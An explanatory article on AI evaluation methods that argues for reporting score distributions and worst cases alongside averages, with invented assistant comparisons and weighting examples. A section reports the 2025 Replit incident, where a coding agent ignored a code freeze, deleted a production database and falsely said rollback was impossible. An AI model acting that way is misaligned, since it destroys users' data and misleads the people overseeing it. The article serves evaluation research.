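# Reporting distributions and worst-case results instead of averages in AI evaluation

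## How AI test results become one score

In an AI evaluation, the evaluator gives an AI system a set of questions or tasks, scores its performance on each, and publishes a summary. A large evaluation yields thousands of scores, which evaluators usually average into one number per system. That number is then used to rank systems or decide whether to deploy them. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that such numbers make systems easy to compare, but objects that readers cannot tell from them where a system tends to succeed and where it tends to fail.

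Evaluators can report the distribution of scores and the worst results instead of the average, but more often they report them alongside it, to show how widely the scores spread and how bad the worst ones were. Older safety-critical industries have long done something similar. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation, where the US regulator's target for the worst outcome is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

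### From an answer to a headline number

The smallest unit of an evaluation is an item, which is one question, task or conversation. A run is one attempt by the system at an item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls these a "task" and a "trial". It advises several runs per item because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

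A grader turns each run into a score. The grader may be a program that checks the answer against a key, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Agents are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, and their scores can depend on whether the grader checks what the agent said or what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A single run's score may already combine several judgements. Some evaluators add up the graders' marks and require a minimum total, while others pass a run only if it satisfies every grader.

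Next the evaluator averages the run scores within each metric, a metric being one measured quality such as task success, factuality or safety. Where runs simply pass or fail, this average is the share that passed. Metrics with different units then need normalisation, which puts them on a common scale, usually 0 to 1. A common formula is

normalised score = (raw score − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

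where the evaluator picks the worst and best values and cuts off anything beyond them. If 20 seconds is the worst response time on the scale and 2 seconds the best, a response time of 11 seconds becomes 0.5. Finally a weighted mean combines the normalised metrics into the aggregate score.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes every step from test results to the Intelligence Index, the score this benchmarking company uses to rank language models. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). One evaluation, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks about long professional documents. Each model attempts every task five times, for a total of 500 runs per model, and a run passes only if the answer meets all the criteria.

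Another test, AA-Briefcase, consists of office projects and produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis computes the rating from comparisons between pairs of submissions, then normalises it as (Elo − 500) / 2000, with limits at 0 and 1. A rating of 500 or less therefore becomes 0, 2,500 or more becomes 1, and the reference model's 1,000 becomes 0.25. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 Elo points within those limits adds 0.75 points to the 100-point index.

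Choices like these determine how much a single answer counts. CritPt, a science test with 40 problems, makes up 10% of the Artificial Analysis index. Accuracy on the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience makes up another 10%, so one CritPt problem affects the index as much as 75 AA-Omniscience questions. Artificial Analysis may well intend this, and anyone can work it out from the weights it publishes. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators seldom consider or explain such decisions carefully. Their example is BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, where a plain average gives sports understanding the same weight as causal reasoning.

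### Where the scores vary

Results vary at five levels: between runs of the same item, between wordings of the same prompt, between items, between groups of items or users, and between metrics. Averaging at any level discards the spread at that level.

A system that passes 100 of the 500 runs of GDP.pdf scores 20%. It may have solved the same 20 tasks on all five attempts, or solved each of the 100 tasks once and failed it four times. Rabanser and colleagues consider a system that fails the same tasks every time much easier to manage, because its developers can find those tasks and put safeguards around them. They also measured how consistent current agents are, using 15 models and two sets of tasks with five runs per task. No model had highly consistent outcomes, even though they turned off the random sampling of words where the provider allowed it.

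The same researchers tested sensitivity to wording by having a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, several models lost a lot. Testing only one wording per item cannot detect this sensitivity. Testing five wordings measures it, but the headline score omits it if it reports only the average.

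Test items differ in difficulty, often by a lot. Anthropic mentions an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so the mean of 70% doesn't describe its performance on either task. A system can also perform worse for some groups of people than for others. Burnell and colleagues describe a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time.

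The last step combines scores from different categories into one total, which can hide large differences between them. Raschka's gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on the Intelligence Index. Its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, so a buyer who wants a model for scientific work would learn little from the total. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately because, they argue, an average would obscure rare but catastrophic harm.

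### The basic statistics

The mean of n scores is their sum divided by their number:

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For the five scores 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the mean is 0.70 and the median is 0.80. If the lowest score fell to 0, the mean would drop to 0.66 but the median would stay at 0.80.

A percentile is the score at a given position when the results are sorted from lowest to highest. The 5th percentile is the score below which 5% of the results fall, so among 1,000 scores it is about the 50th from the bottom. The median is the 50th percentile.

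In a weighted mean each score counts in proportion to a weight w:

weighted mean = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Equal weights give the ordinary mean. An evaluator who takes the plain mean of four metrics has therefore chosen weights too, namely 25% each.

All of these figures come from a limited sample of items and runs, and another sample would have given somewhat different ones. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. It is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the mean of many independent scores the simplest version is

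mean ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean. For a pass rate p, s is √(p(1 − p)). A system that passes 80 of 100 items thus has a pass rate of 0.80 with an interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.88. This interval concerns the mean alone. With enough items it becomes very narrow, and single results can still lie far outside it.

### Two invented examples

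Two pairs of imaginary assistants make these ideas concrete. The numbers are invented and describe no real product.

Assistants A and B each have four metrics, already normalised so that 1 is best.

| | Task success | Speed | Factuality | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Assistant B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A's overall score is 0.01 higher than B's even though its safety score is 0.35 lower, because its better results on the other three metrics more than offset the difference.

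Assistants C and D each handle 1,000 conversations, and each conversation is scored only on quality. A score of 0 means a severe failure, such as losing a customer's records.

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant C | 0.95 on 980 conversations, 0 on 20 | 0.931 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Assistant D | 0.92 on all 1,000 | 0.920 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

C has a higher mean and median than D, but it fails completely in one conversation out of fifty. In both pairs, the system with the higher mean has the worse failure. For A and B, the failure is in one metric, so a table of metrics is enough to reveal it. C's failure is in a few conversations within one metric, so a reader would need the individual scores or some summary of the low ones to see it.

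The examples prove only that such a reversal is possible. How often it happens in real evaluations has to be measured, and the gaps between the means here are deliberately small. Rabanser and colleagues construct a similar case with no gap, in which two file-management agents both have 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place. The other twice permanently deletes documents from a shared drive, and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

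### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit behaved much like that second agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), he had put the project under a code freeze, a ban on changes to the live system with the real data. The agent ran commands anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. He recovered the data manually.

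Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible". The company then began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

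It is less clear how well the agent had done in tests beforehand. Rabanser and colleagues place it among agents "judged to be capable during internal assessments" but cite no scores for it. Lemkin's impressions loosely fit that description, though they are one user's opinion and not a test result. Tom's Hardware reports that he had complained of rogue changes and invented data but still seemed positive on balance at the end of the eighth day, the day before he found the database gone.

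Rabanser and colleagues also argue that a score for the severity of errors would have given warning of destructive actions, and that testing with paraphrased instructions would have shown whether the ban on deleting the database held under other wordings. This is a judgement made in hindsight, since their experiments did not include Replit's product. But both measurements would provide information that a mean success rate does not contain, because the mean counts a deleted database and a misnamed folder each as one failed run.

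## How normalising and averaging hide severe failures

A headline number leaves out the severity of failures. It also loses information when an evaluator puts different metrics on a common scale, and loses more when the evaluator averages them. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many statistics into one index, as statisticians do to rank countries, warns that an index "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent.

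### Putting metrics on one scale

Normalisation determines how much a point on one metric counts relative to a point on another. The simplest method uses the formula from the first section, with fixed worst and best values for each metric. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains how the company did this for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of language models. The worst value is the score that random guessing would earn, and the best is a perfect score. GPQA, a science test, has four options per question, so guessing earns 0.25 and a raw score of 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.467.

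Any GPQA score below 0.25 becomes 0, so a model that guesses looks the same as one that is reliably wrong. The same thing happens on any scale that is cut off. If 20 seconds is the worst response time on the scale, a reply after 20 seconds and a reply after ten minutes both score 0. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping values outside the range. It also moved the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and warns that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references.

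The choice of reference points can determine which system ranks first. Suppose an evaluator sets the bottom of the safety scale at 0.50 instead of 0. Assistant A's safety score then drops from 0.55 to 0.10, and assistant B's from 0.90 to 0.80. A's mean falls to 0.73 and B's to about 0.81, so B now leads.

A badly chosen reference can also let one test dominate the others. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a set of Atari games as tests for learning programs, tried dividing each program's score by that of a random player. The random player scores close to 0 in Freeway, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands. Normalising to a larger set of simple players helped with most games, but one method still looked far better than its rivals on average only because of its result in Zaxxon. *The Reactor* (2017) describes a similar distortion in scores normalised to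 human players, where the mean gives more weight to games that computers are good at and humans are bad at.

Evaluators without natural reference points often use the compared systems themselves. In min-max scaling, the lowest and highest scores among those systems become 0 and 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, ranks each model by the median of its first five successful runs, so failed runs are left out of the median.

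With only two systems, every min-max score is 0 or 1. A gets 1 on task success, speed and factuality and 0 on safety, so its mean is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. Scaling has turned both the factuality gap of 0.06 and the safety gap of 0.35 into a gap of 1. The OECD describes a milder form of this effect, in which min-max scaling widens the range of metrics whose values lie close together. The scaled scores also don't show whether the best system performs well. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, one program got a scaled score of 1.0 on the game Venture, although no program came close to a human's score.

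Adding another system can even reverse the order of the first two. Suppose a third assistant scores 0.50 on task success, speed and factuality and 0.55 on safety. It is last or joint last on every measure, but it lowers the bottom of three scales, which raises B's normalised mean from 0.25 to 0.78. A's stays at 0.75, so B now ranks above A.

A z-score measures how far a system lies from the average of the compared systems, in units of their standard deviation:

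z = (score − mean of the systems) / standard deviation of the systems

*ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, averages z-scores over datasets in one of its two rankings. This removes differences in difficulty between datasets and keeps some information about the size of gaps between systems, but a severe failure by one system also increases the standard deviation in the z-score's denominator. For example, if nine systems score 0.90 on safety, a tenth has a z-score of −3 whether it scores 0.85 or 0.

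A win rate discards the size of gaps altogether. It is the share of the other systems that a system beats on a metric, and evaluators average it over metrics:

win rate = number of systems beaten / number of other systems

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar method, an Elo rating computed from wins, draws and losses on each benchmark. It reasonably avoids a plain average, which would mix differences in ability with differences in scale. Leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8 on GPQA but cluster near 0.95 on HellaSwag, an older language test. However, the Elo rating treats a loss by 0.01 the same as a loss by 0.90. If wins were counted conversation by conversation, assistant C would beat assistant D 98% of the time, so win rates can favour a risky system.

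*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), a Stanford University leaderboard, ranked models by their mean score instead of the mean win rate used in earlier HELM leaderboards. The win rate depended on which models were in the comparison, and small changes in scores could reverse the ranking.

The table shows each method's result for A and B, and then what happens if A's safety score falls from 0.55 to 0.10 while everything else stays the same.

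| Method | A | B | A with safety 0.10 | B in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed references, 0 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Min-max over the pair | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Z-score over the pair | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Win rate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Only the fixed references show the drop. Comparing just two systems is the extreme case, and all three relative methods become less crude with more systems. But they still measure a failure only against the other systems, so if every system is unsafe, the least unsafe one gets a good score.

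### Compensation

Even with good normalisation, good scores on some metrics can offset a bad score on another, which is called compensation. A beats B by 0.16 on task success, 0.17 on speed and 0.06 on factuality, for a total of 0.39, but loses by 0.35 on safety. The difference of 0.04, divided by four metrics, gives A its lead of 0.01. With equal weights, a point of speed always makes up for a point of safety, however low the safety score already is. A would keep its lead until its safety score fell to 0.51.

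Developers can exploit averaging. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to take first place on a leaderboard. If a model's mean over m datasets trails the leader's by Δ, it needs a total gain of m × Δ to catch up, and the developer can train on the datasets where its scores would rise most. B's mean over four metrics is 0.01 below A's, so a gain of 0.05 in speed alone would put it ahead. According to the paper, well-known test suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU use the arithmetic mean by default, despite long-standing criticism that it adds up improvements that may not be comparable.

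Changing the weights would not remove the problem. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that any weighted arithmetic mean with at least two metrics and positive weights can rank a system first even if it is worse than another system on a critical metric. Let the score be S = w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ, where each metric q lies between 0 and 1 and the weights w sum to 1. Lonkar constructs two systems, called X and Y here.

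1. Pick the critical metric and call its weight w. Since the other metrics have positive weights too, w is less than 1.
2. Give X a score of 0 on the critical metric and 1 on all the others. Its total is S(X) = 1 − w.
3. Give Y the same score b on every metric. Its total is S(Y) = b, because the weights add up to 1.
4. Choose a b that is above 0 but below 1 − w. Then X has the higher total, although it scores 0 on the critical metric and Y scores b.

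With four equal weights, X gets 0.75 and beats a system that scores 0.70 on everything. If the critical metric had a weight of 0.9, X would get 0.10 and could beat only very poor systems. A heavier weight makes such reversals less likely but does not rule them out. Lonkar does not conclude that composite scores are useless. They can rank systems that have already met separate minimum requirements (floors) on the critical metrics, but they cannot show that a system meets those requirements.

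The proof also doesn't show how often real rankings depend on compensation, and there is evidence that some hardly do. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use tools in long financial tasks, ranked 13 models by the mean of nine normalised metrics and then repeated the ranking with other methods. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.974 between the mean and median rankings. That corresponds to one of the 78 pairs of models changing order. The top three and top five stayed the same.

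This is good evidence that no model in *FinTrace* ranked high because of one or two unusually good scores. But several of the nine metrics measure closely related qualities, such as logical progression and final answer quality, which probably rise and fall together, while speed and safety need not. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the top model is good enough on every metric, and the median is even less sensitive than the mean to a single terrible score.

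### Geometric means and minimums

An evaluator who wants less compensation can change the type of average. The arithmetic mean and its main alternatives belong to one family, the power means:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The smaller p is, the more the low scores count. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, and as p goes to minus infinity it gives the minimum.

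| Power p | Average | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.840 | 0.830 |
| 0 (limit) | Geometric mean | 0.820 | 0.829 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.796 | 0.828 |
| −∞ (limit) | Minimum | 0.550 | 0.780 |

B's scores are close together, so its average barely changes until p is very low. A's average falls steadily as p decreases, and drops below B's when p is slightly below one half.

*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that produce long videos, uses the geometric mean for its quality score. It compares three scores of 0.6 with the scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. *VAHBench* rejects the minimum because it ignores improvements in every metric but the worst. The geometric mean rises when any metric improves, and rises most when the weakest one does. For A, an extra 0.01 on safety adds about 0.0037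 to the geometric mean and an extra 0.01 on task success adds 0.0021, whereas either would add 0.0025 to the arithmetic mean.

This gives developers a reason to work on their weakest metric, a point the OECD makes about governments. The United Nations used similar reasoning in 2010 when it changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the old formula had treated life expectancy, education and income as perfect substitutes.

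The geometric mean limits how far high scores can make up for low ones, but doesn't prevent it. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a system for searching financial documents, uses it to combine three ratios between measured performance and deployment requirements. With equal weights, doubling one ratio exactly makes up for halving another. A system with perfect task success, speed and factuality would need a safety score of only 0.48 to beat B's geometric mean of 0.829. The OECD considers both the arithmetic and the geometric mean unsuitable when no amount of speed should make up for poor safety.

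Zeros cause a different problem, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The geometric mean of C's 1,000 conversations is therefore 0, and it would be 0 whether C had failed in one conversation or 900. The usual remedy is to replace zeros with a small positive number, but the result then depends on that number. C's geometric mean is 0.87 if each zero is replaced with 0.01, but 0.63 if it is replaced with one billionth.

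*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, applies min-max scaling to each metric, replaces zeros with one billionth, and then takes the geometric mean. The scaling gives the worst organisation on each metric exactly zero, unless all of them perform alike. If A and B were scored this way as a pair, A would have one zero and B three, and A's geometric mean would be about 30,000 times as high as B's. B does so badly because min-max scaling turns its respectable scores into the lowest possible ones, which the geometric mean then penalises.

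The geometric mean also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Multiplying all the scores on a metric by a positive constant does not change how systems rank by geometric mean, but adding a constant can. Suppose judges rate two systems from 1 to 10 on two metrics. One system gets 4 and 4, the other 2 and 9, so their geometric means are 4.0 and 4.2. If the evaluator rescales the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the geometric means become 0.33 and 0.31, and the order reverses. The order of the arithmetic means stays the same. Many AI scores, including Elo ratings, have an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the absolute values of its Capabilities Index as meaningless by themselves, although differences between models can be compared, so a geometric mean of those values would be meaningless too.

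### Failures of unequal weight

Choosing a better average does not help if the scores are too coarse. For *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or error rates, more than any other type of metric. The researchers then identified the assumptions needed to treat accuracy as a measure of a model's usefulness.

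They start from the question of how a model will interact with the people and systems around it. Someone who assumes that only consequences matter, that predictions and correct answers capture all the relevant context, and that benefits and harms are numbers one can average, can replace that question with the expected utility of a prediction ŷ when the correct answer is y:

value of the model = E[u(ŷ, y)]

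where u is the utility of one prediction and E is its mean over all cases. If u is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, the formula reduces to the probability that ŷ = y, which is accuracy. All wrong answers then count the same. A program that labels a photograph of a person as an animal loses no more than one that confuses two breeds of dog. Common error measures for numerical predictions do take the size of an error into account, but not its direction, so an overestimate counts the same as an equal underestimate.

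Lonkar gives an example from finance using the character error rate, a standard measure for programs that read scanned documents. It divides the number of single-character corrections a transcript needs by the number of characters in the original. Turning a misread 12,500.00 back into 1,250.00 takes three corrections, as many as fixing three misread letters in a paragraph of text. Even when important fields have more weight, many correct minor fields can dilute one critical error. If a document has 199 ordinary fields with weight 1 and one critical field with weight 10, getting only the critical field wrong gives a weighted loss of 10/209, or less than 5%.

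Burnell and colleagues make a broader case against reporting only aggregates. They argue that an aggregate hides where a system fails and also depends on which items happen to be in the test. In their example, a face classifier made far more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. Its accuracy would be 82% on a test with equal numbers from these two groups, and 96% on a test with nine lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman.

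Another of their examples is an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six human radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. Its researchers could not easily explain why. A hospital that looked only at the overall result might replace its radiologists, but seeing the breakdown would give it a reason to use both the system and its radiologists.

Burnell and colleagues propose breaking results down by features that might affect performance and publishing the result for every item, so that others can look for patterns the developers missed. They cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They acknowledge that labelling items takes work and that differences in small subsets may be due to chance. They accept breakdowns in place of aggregates or alongside them, and think the effort should depend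 on how much harm a failure could do.

### When the mean is the right summary

Unlike the other power means, the arithmetic mean gives the total when multiplied by the number of results, so it is the right summary for a user who cares about the total. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) makes this argument for the running times of programs. Suppose one version of a program takes 1 second on one job and 100 seconds on another, while a second version takes 20 seconds on each. The first version has the lower geometric mean, 10 seconds compared with 20, but it takes 101 seconds to finish both jobs, while the second takes 40.

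The minimum can also mislead, because a system that fails on one document in a million has the same minimum as one that fails on all of them.

Averages can also take severity into account, provided that the scores do. Lonkar uses the mean loss to decide when a person should check a document reader's output. Let q be the probability that a field is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a check and r the probability that an error remains after the check. Accepting the output costs (1 − q)L on average and checking it costs c + rL, so a check pays off if

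q < 1 − r − c/L

If a check costs $5 and r is 1%, a field where an error would cost $500 needs checking whenever q is below 98%. If an error would cost $50, the threshold falls to 89%. Fields with more expensive errors therefore get more scrutiny without any special treatment of worst cases.

This defence of the mean holds only if the scores measure value, losses add up over many uses, and no single loss is ruinous.

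Pass marks and quality ratings usually measure value less directly than time, money and computing costs do, which matters when comparing C and D. C scores 0.03 higher than D in each of 980 conversations and 0.92 lower in each of the other 20, so its mean is 0.011 higher. Comparing the means treats the loss of a customer's records as no worse than about 31 slightly poorer conversations. If the evaluator scored each lost set of records at −1 instead of 0, C's mean would fall to 0.911, below D's 0.920. C has the higher mean despite being the worse assistant because 0 is too mild a score for the failure, and a better scale would be enough to correct the ranking.

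Such a scale may be hard to find. Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that a single number can always capture different kinds of benefit and harm, or harms to different people. Lonkar recommends putting a monetary value on losses only where evidence supports it, and otherwise reporting how often errors in each severity class occur.

Whether gains can offset losses depends on who bears the losses. A company that uses an AI system to read thousands of receipts a day can offset a few errors with a large saving. But a customer who contacts C once and loses their records gets no benefit from C's other 999 conversations. Even for the company, the mean predicts the total only if the test items resemble the real work, and many benchmarks are not designed to do that.

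A ruinous loss is one the user cannot recover from, so later successes cannot make up for it. If a single severe failure would put a company out of business, and failures were independent, C's failure rate of 2% would give the company a 13% chance of surviving 100 conversations. C's mean score of 0.931 would be correct but useless to the owner. Most benchmark questions carry no such risk, and neither do everyday uses such as drafting text that a person will read before sending. Agents that can delete live data and systems that drive cars or diagnose illness may well carry it. For ordinary high-volume work in which errors are similar and do little harm, the mean is a sound basis for choosing a model. Evaluations of safety and of agents with broad permissions usually fail at least one of the conditions for relying on the mean, most often because the scores do not reflect how much harm a failure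 does.

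## Setting weights for safety, factuality and other priorities

An evaluator who averages several metrics has to decide how much each one counts. Equal weights put assistant A just ahead of assistant B, and a reader who thinks B is better may disagree with those weights.

### Weights as exchange rates

A weight determines how much of one metric makes up for a loss on another, and this depends on the scales as much as on the weight itself. Suppose the speed scale runs from 20 seconds at the bottom to 2 seconds at the top, so that 0.01 on the scale is 0.18 seconds. With equal weights, an assistant that loses 0.01 on safety can make up for it by replying 0.18 seconds faster. If the evaluator moves the bottom of the speed scale to 38 seconds, the assistant has to be 0.36 seconds faster instead. Both weights are still 25%, but a second is now worth half as much. In general,

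units of metric 2 that offset one unit of metric 1 = (w₁ / r₁) / (w₂ / r₂)

where w is a metric's weight and r is the distance between the worst and best values on its scale, in the original units.

This explains why B took the lead in the previous section when the bottom of the safety scale moved from 0 to 0.50. The change halved r for safety and so doubled the value of each safety point. Equal weights on the shorter scale give A and B the same ranking as weights of 40% for safety and 20% for each other metric on the original scale. Readers therefore learn little from published weights unless they also know the scales.

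The effect of equal weights also depends on how many metrics the evaluator includes for each quality. If an evaluator adds a second measure of speed to the four metrics, such as the time until the first word appears, speed's share of the total rises from 25% to 40%. The OECD handbook warns about this kind of double counting.

How much weight would safety need to put B ahead? Let w be the weight of safety, and let the other three metrics share the rest equally. A leads on those three by 0.13 on average and trails on safety by 0.35, so A has the higher total as long as

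0.13 × (1 − w) > 0.35 × w

which means w must be below 0.13 / 0.48, or about 27%. Equal weights put safety only two percentage points below that.

### Swing weighting

The OECD handbook describes several ways to choose weights. Statistical methods derive them from correlations between metrics. These methods can correct for overlap, but correlations don't measure how much a metric matters. In other methods, people set the weights, for example when experts divide a fixed number of points among the metrics. The handbook describes weights as value judgements whichever method produces them.

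A rating of how important safety is has no definite meaning unless it refers to a specific change in safety. Almost everyone will say that safety is more important than speed, but few would accept an hour's wait for a barely measurable gain in safety. Decision analysts avoid this problem with swing weighting, in which people value a specific improvement on each metric.

1. Fix the worst and best values of every metric and describe in ordinary terms what they mean.
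2. Imagine a system with the worst value on every metric.
3. Choose the one metric you would most want to raise from its worst value to its best. Give this improvement, or swing, 100 points.
4. Give every other swing points in proportion. A swing that is worth half as much gets 50.
5. Divide each metric's points by the total to get its weight.
6. Translate the weights back into concrete trade-offs and revise the points if any of them seem wrong.

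Suppose a company gives 100 points to the full range of safety, 60 each to factuality and task success, and 20 to speed.

| Metric | Points | Weight | Contribution to A's score | Contribution to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | 0.417 | 0.229 | 0.375 |
| Factuality | 60 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
| Task success | 60 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| Speed | 20 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.065 |
| Total | 240 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

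B now leads by 0.08. Safety has five times as many points as speed, so a gain of 0.01 in safety offsets a loss of 0.05 in speed, or 0.9 seconds on the scale from 20 seconds to 2. For the check in step 6, the company can ask whether it would accept replies that take 0.9 seconds longer in return for a gain of 0.01 in safety.

The points have to change when a scale does. If the safety scale starts at 0.50 instead of 0, its swing is half as large and should get 50 points. A then has 135.6 points out of 190 and B has 154.0, so B still leads by 18.4 points. An evaluator who kept the 100 points on the shorter scale would unintentionally double the value of safety.

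The method assumes that equal steps along a scale are equally valuable. This is doubtful for safety, where going from 0.50 to 0.60 may leave a system as unusable as before. The method also lets a high score on one priority offset a low score on another, so a requirement that must be met regardless of other scores needs a minimum score instead of a weight.

### Testing the weights

A weight of exactly 0.417 is hard to justify, so the evaluator should find out how far the weights can move before the ranking changes. Changing one priority's points at a time, A would overtake B if safety had fewer than 47 points, speed more than 128, task success more than 175 or factuality more than 367. Only someone with very different priorities from the company's would choose A. The OECD handbook recommends varying the normalisation and the type of average too.

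Evaluators can also consider all possible weights together. If every combination of four weights adding up to 1 is equally likely, A leads in 61% of them. But that 61% includes many combinations that hardly anyone would want, such as 70% for speed. Evaluators who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that safety deserves the largest of the four, and B leads in about 99.9% of the combinations that meet that condition.

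### Weights that users can change

Readers of a public leaderboard have different priorities, so one option is to let them set the weights. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) described a platform that did this for language programs. The platform measured each program's task performance, throughput (examples processed per second), memory use, fairness and robustness, and combined them into a total, the Dynascore. When readers changed the weights, they could see how the ranking changed.

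Ma and colleagues needed a common unit before they could apply any weights, and they chose points of performance. They sorted the programs by performance and compared each with the next one down. For every such pair they divided the difference in, say, memory by the difference in performance, ignoring the sign, and then averaged the results to get an exchange rate. In their example, an average of 0.5 gigabytes per point of accuracy makes a saving of one gigabyte worth two points. The total is then

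Dynascore = sum over metrics of weight × (metric value / exchange rate)

By default, performance has 50% of the weight and the other four metrics have 12.5% each. A user who doubles the weight of memory to 25% in effect doubles the number of performance points that a gigabyte is worth.

The weights strongly affected the rankings in the platform's test of sentiment analysis, in which programs judge whether a text is positive or negative. FastText, a small and fast program, came last of seven under the default weights. It rose to third when Ma and colleagues moved some of the weight from performance to throughput and memory, although its performance score was 53 and the leader's was 76. The new ranking could suit an engineer fitting a program onto a small device.

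The default exchange rates are harder to justify because they reflect trade-offs among the programs that developers happened to build, which may not match what any user wants. In the published sentiment results, one point of fairness is worth roughly 1.9 points of performance. Removing the two weakest programs would raise that to about 4, without any change in how much users value fairness. Ma and colleagues present the rates only as a starting point for users to adjust, and advise anyone who reports a Dynascore to include the weights and the other programs' scores.

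A poorly designed metric can also make the total score misleading, even when the weights are sensible. The fairness metric measured how often a program kept its prediction when the researchers changed names or pronouns in the text, and the robustness metric did the same for changes such as typing errors. A baseline that always gave the most common answer never changed its prediction, so it scored 100 on both. Its total on sentiment analysis was slightly higher than FastText's, even though its performance score was only 36. Ma and colleagues gave performance half the weight because equal weights would have favoured such useless but efficient programs even more.

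*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) describes Dynascores as well suited to search engine leaderboards because the organisers can choose the weights. It also lists the simpler option of setting a limit on response time or cost and ranking the systems within that limit by accuracy.

Adjustable weights help people who read a leaderboard, but a system's failures often affect people who never see it. Suppose the company that runs an assistant gives safety and factuality 20% each and task success and speed 30% each. A then leads by 0.04. The company's customers might prefer the swing weights above, under which B leads by 0.08. Averaging the two sets of weights would put B ahead by 0.02 and hide that the two groups disagree. Publishing the result under each group's weights, along with who chose them, is more informative.

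### The price of a wrong answer

Even a factuality test with only one metric involves a weighting, because it sets how a wrong answer scores relative to no answer. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a system loses no points by guessing.

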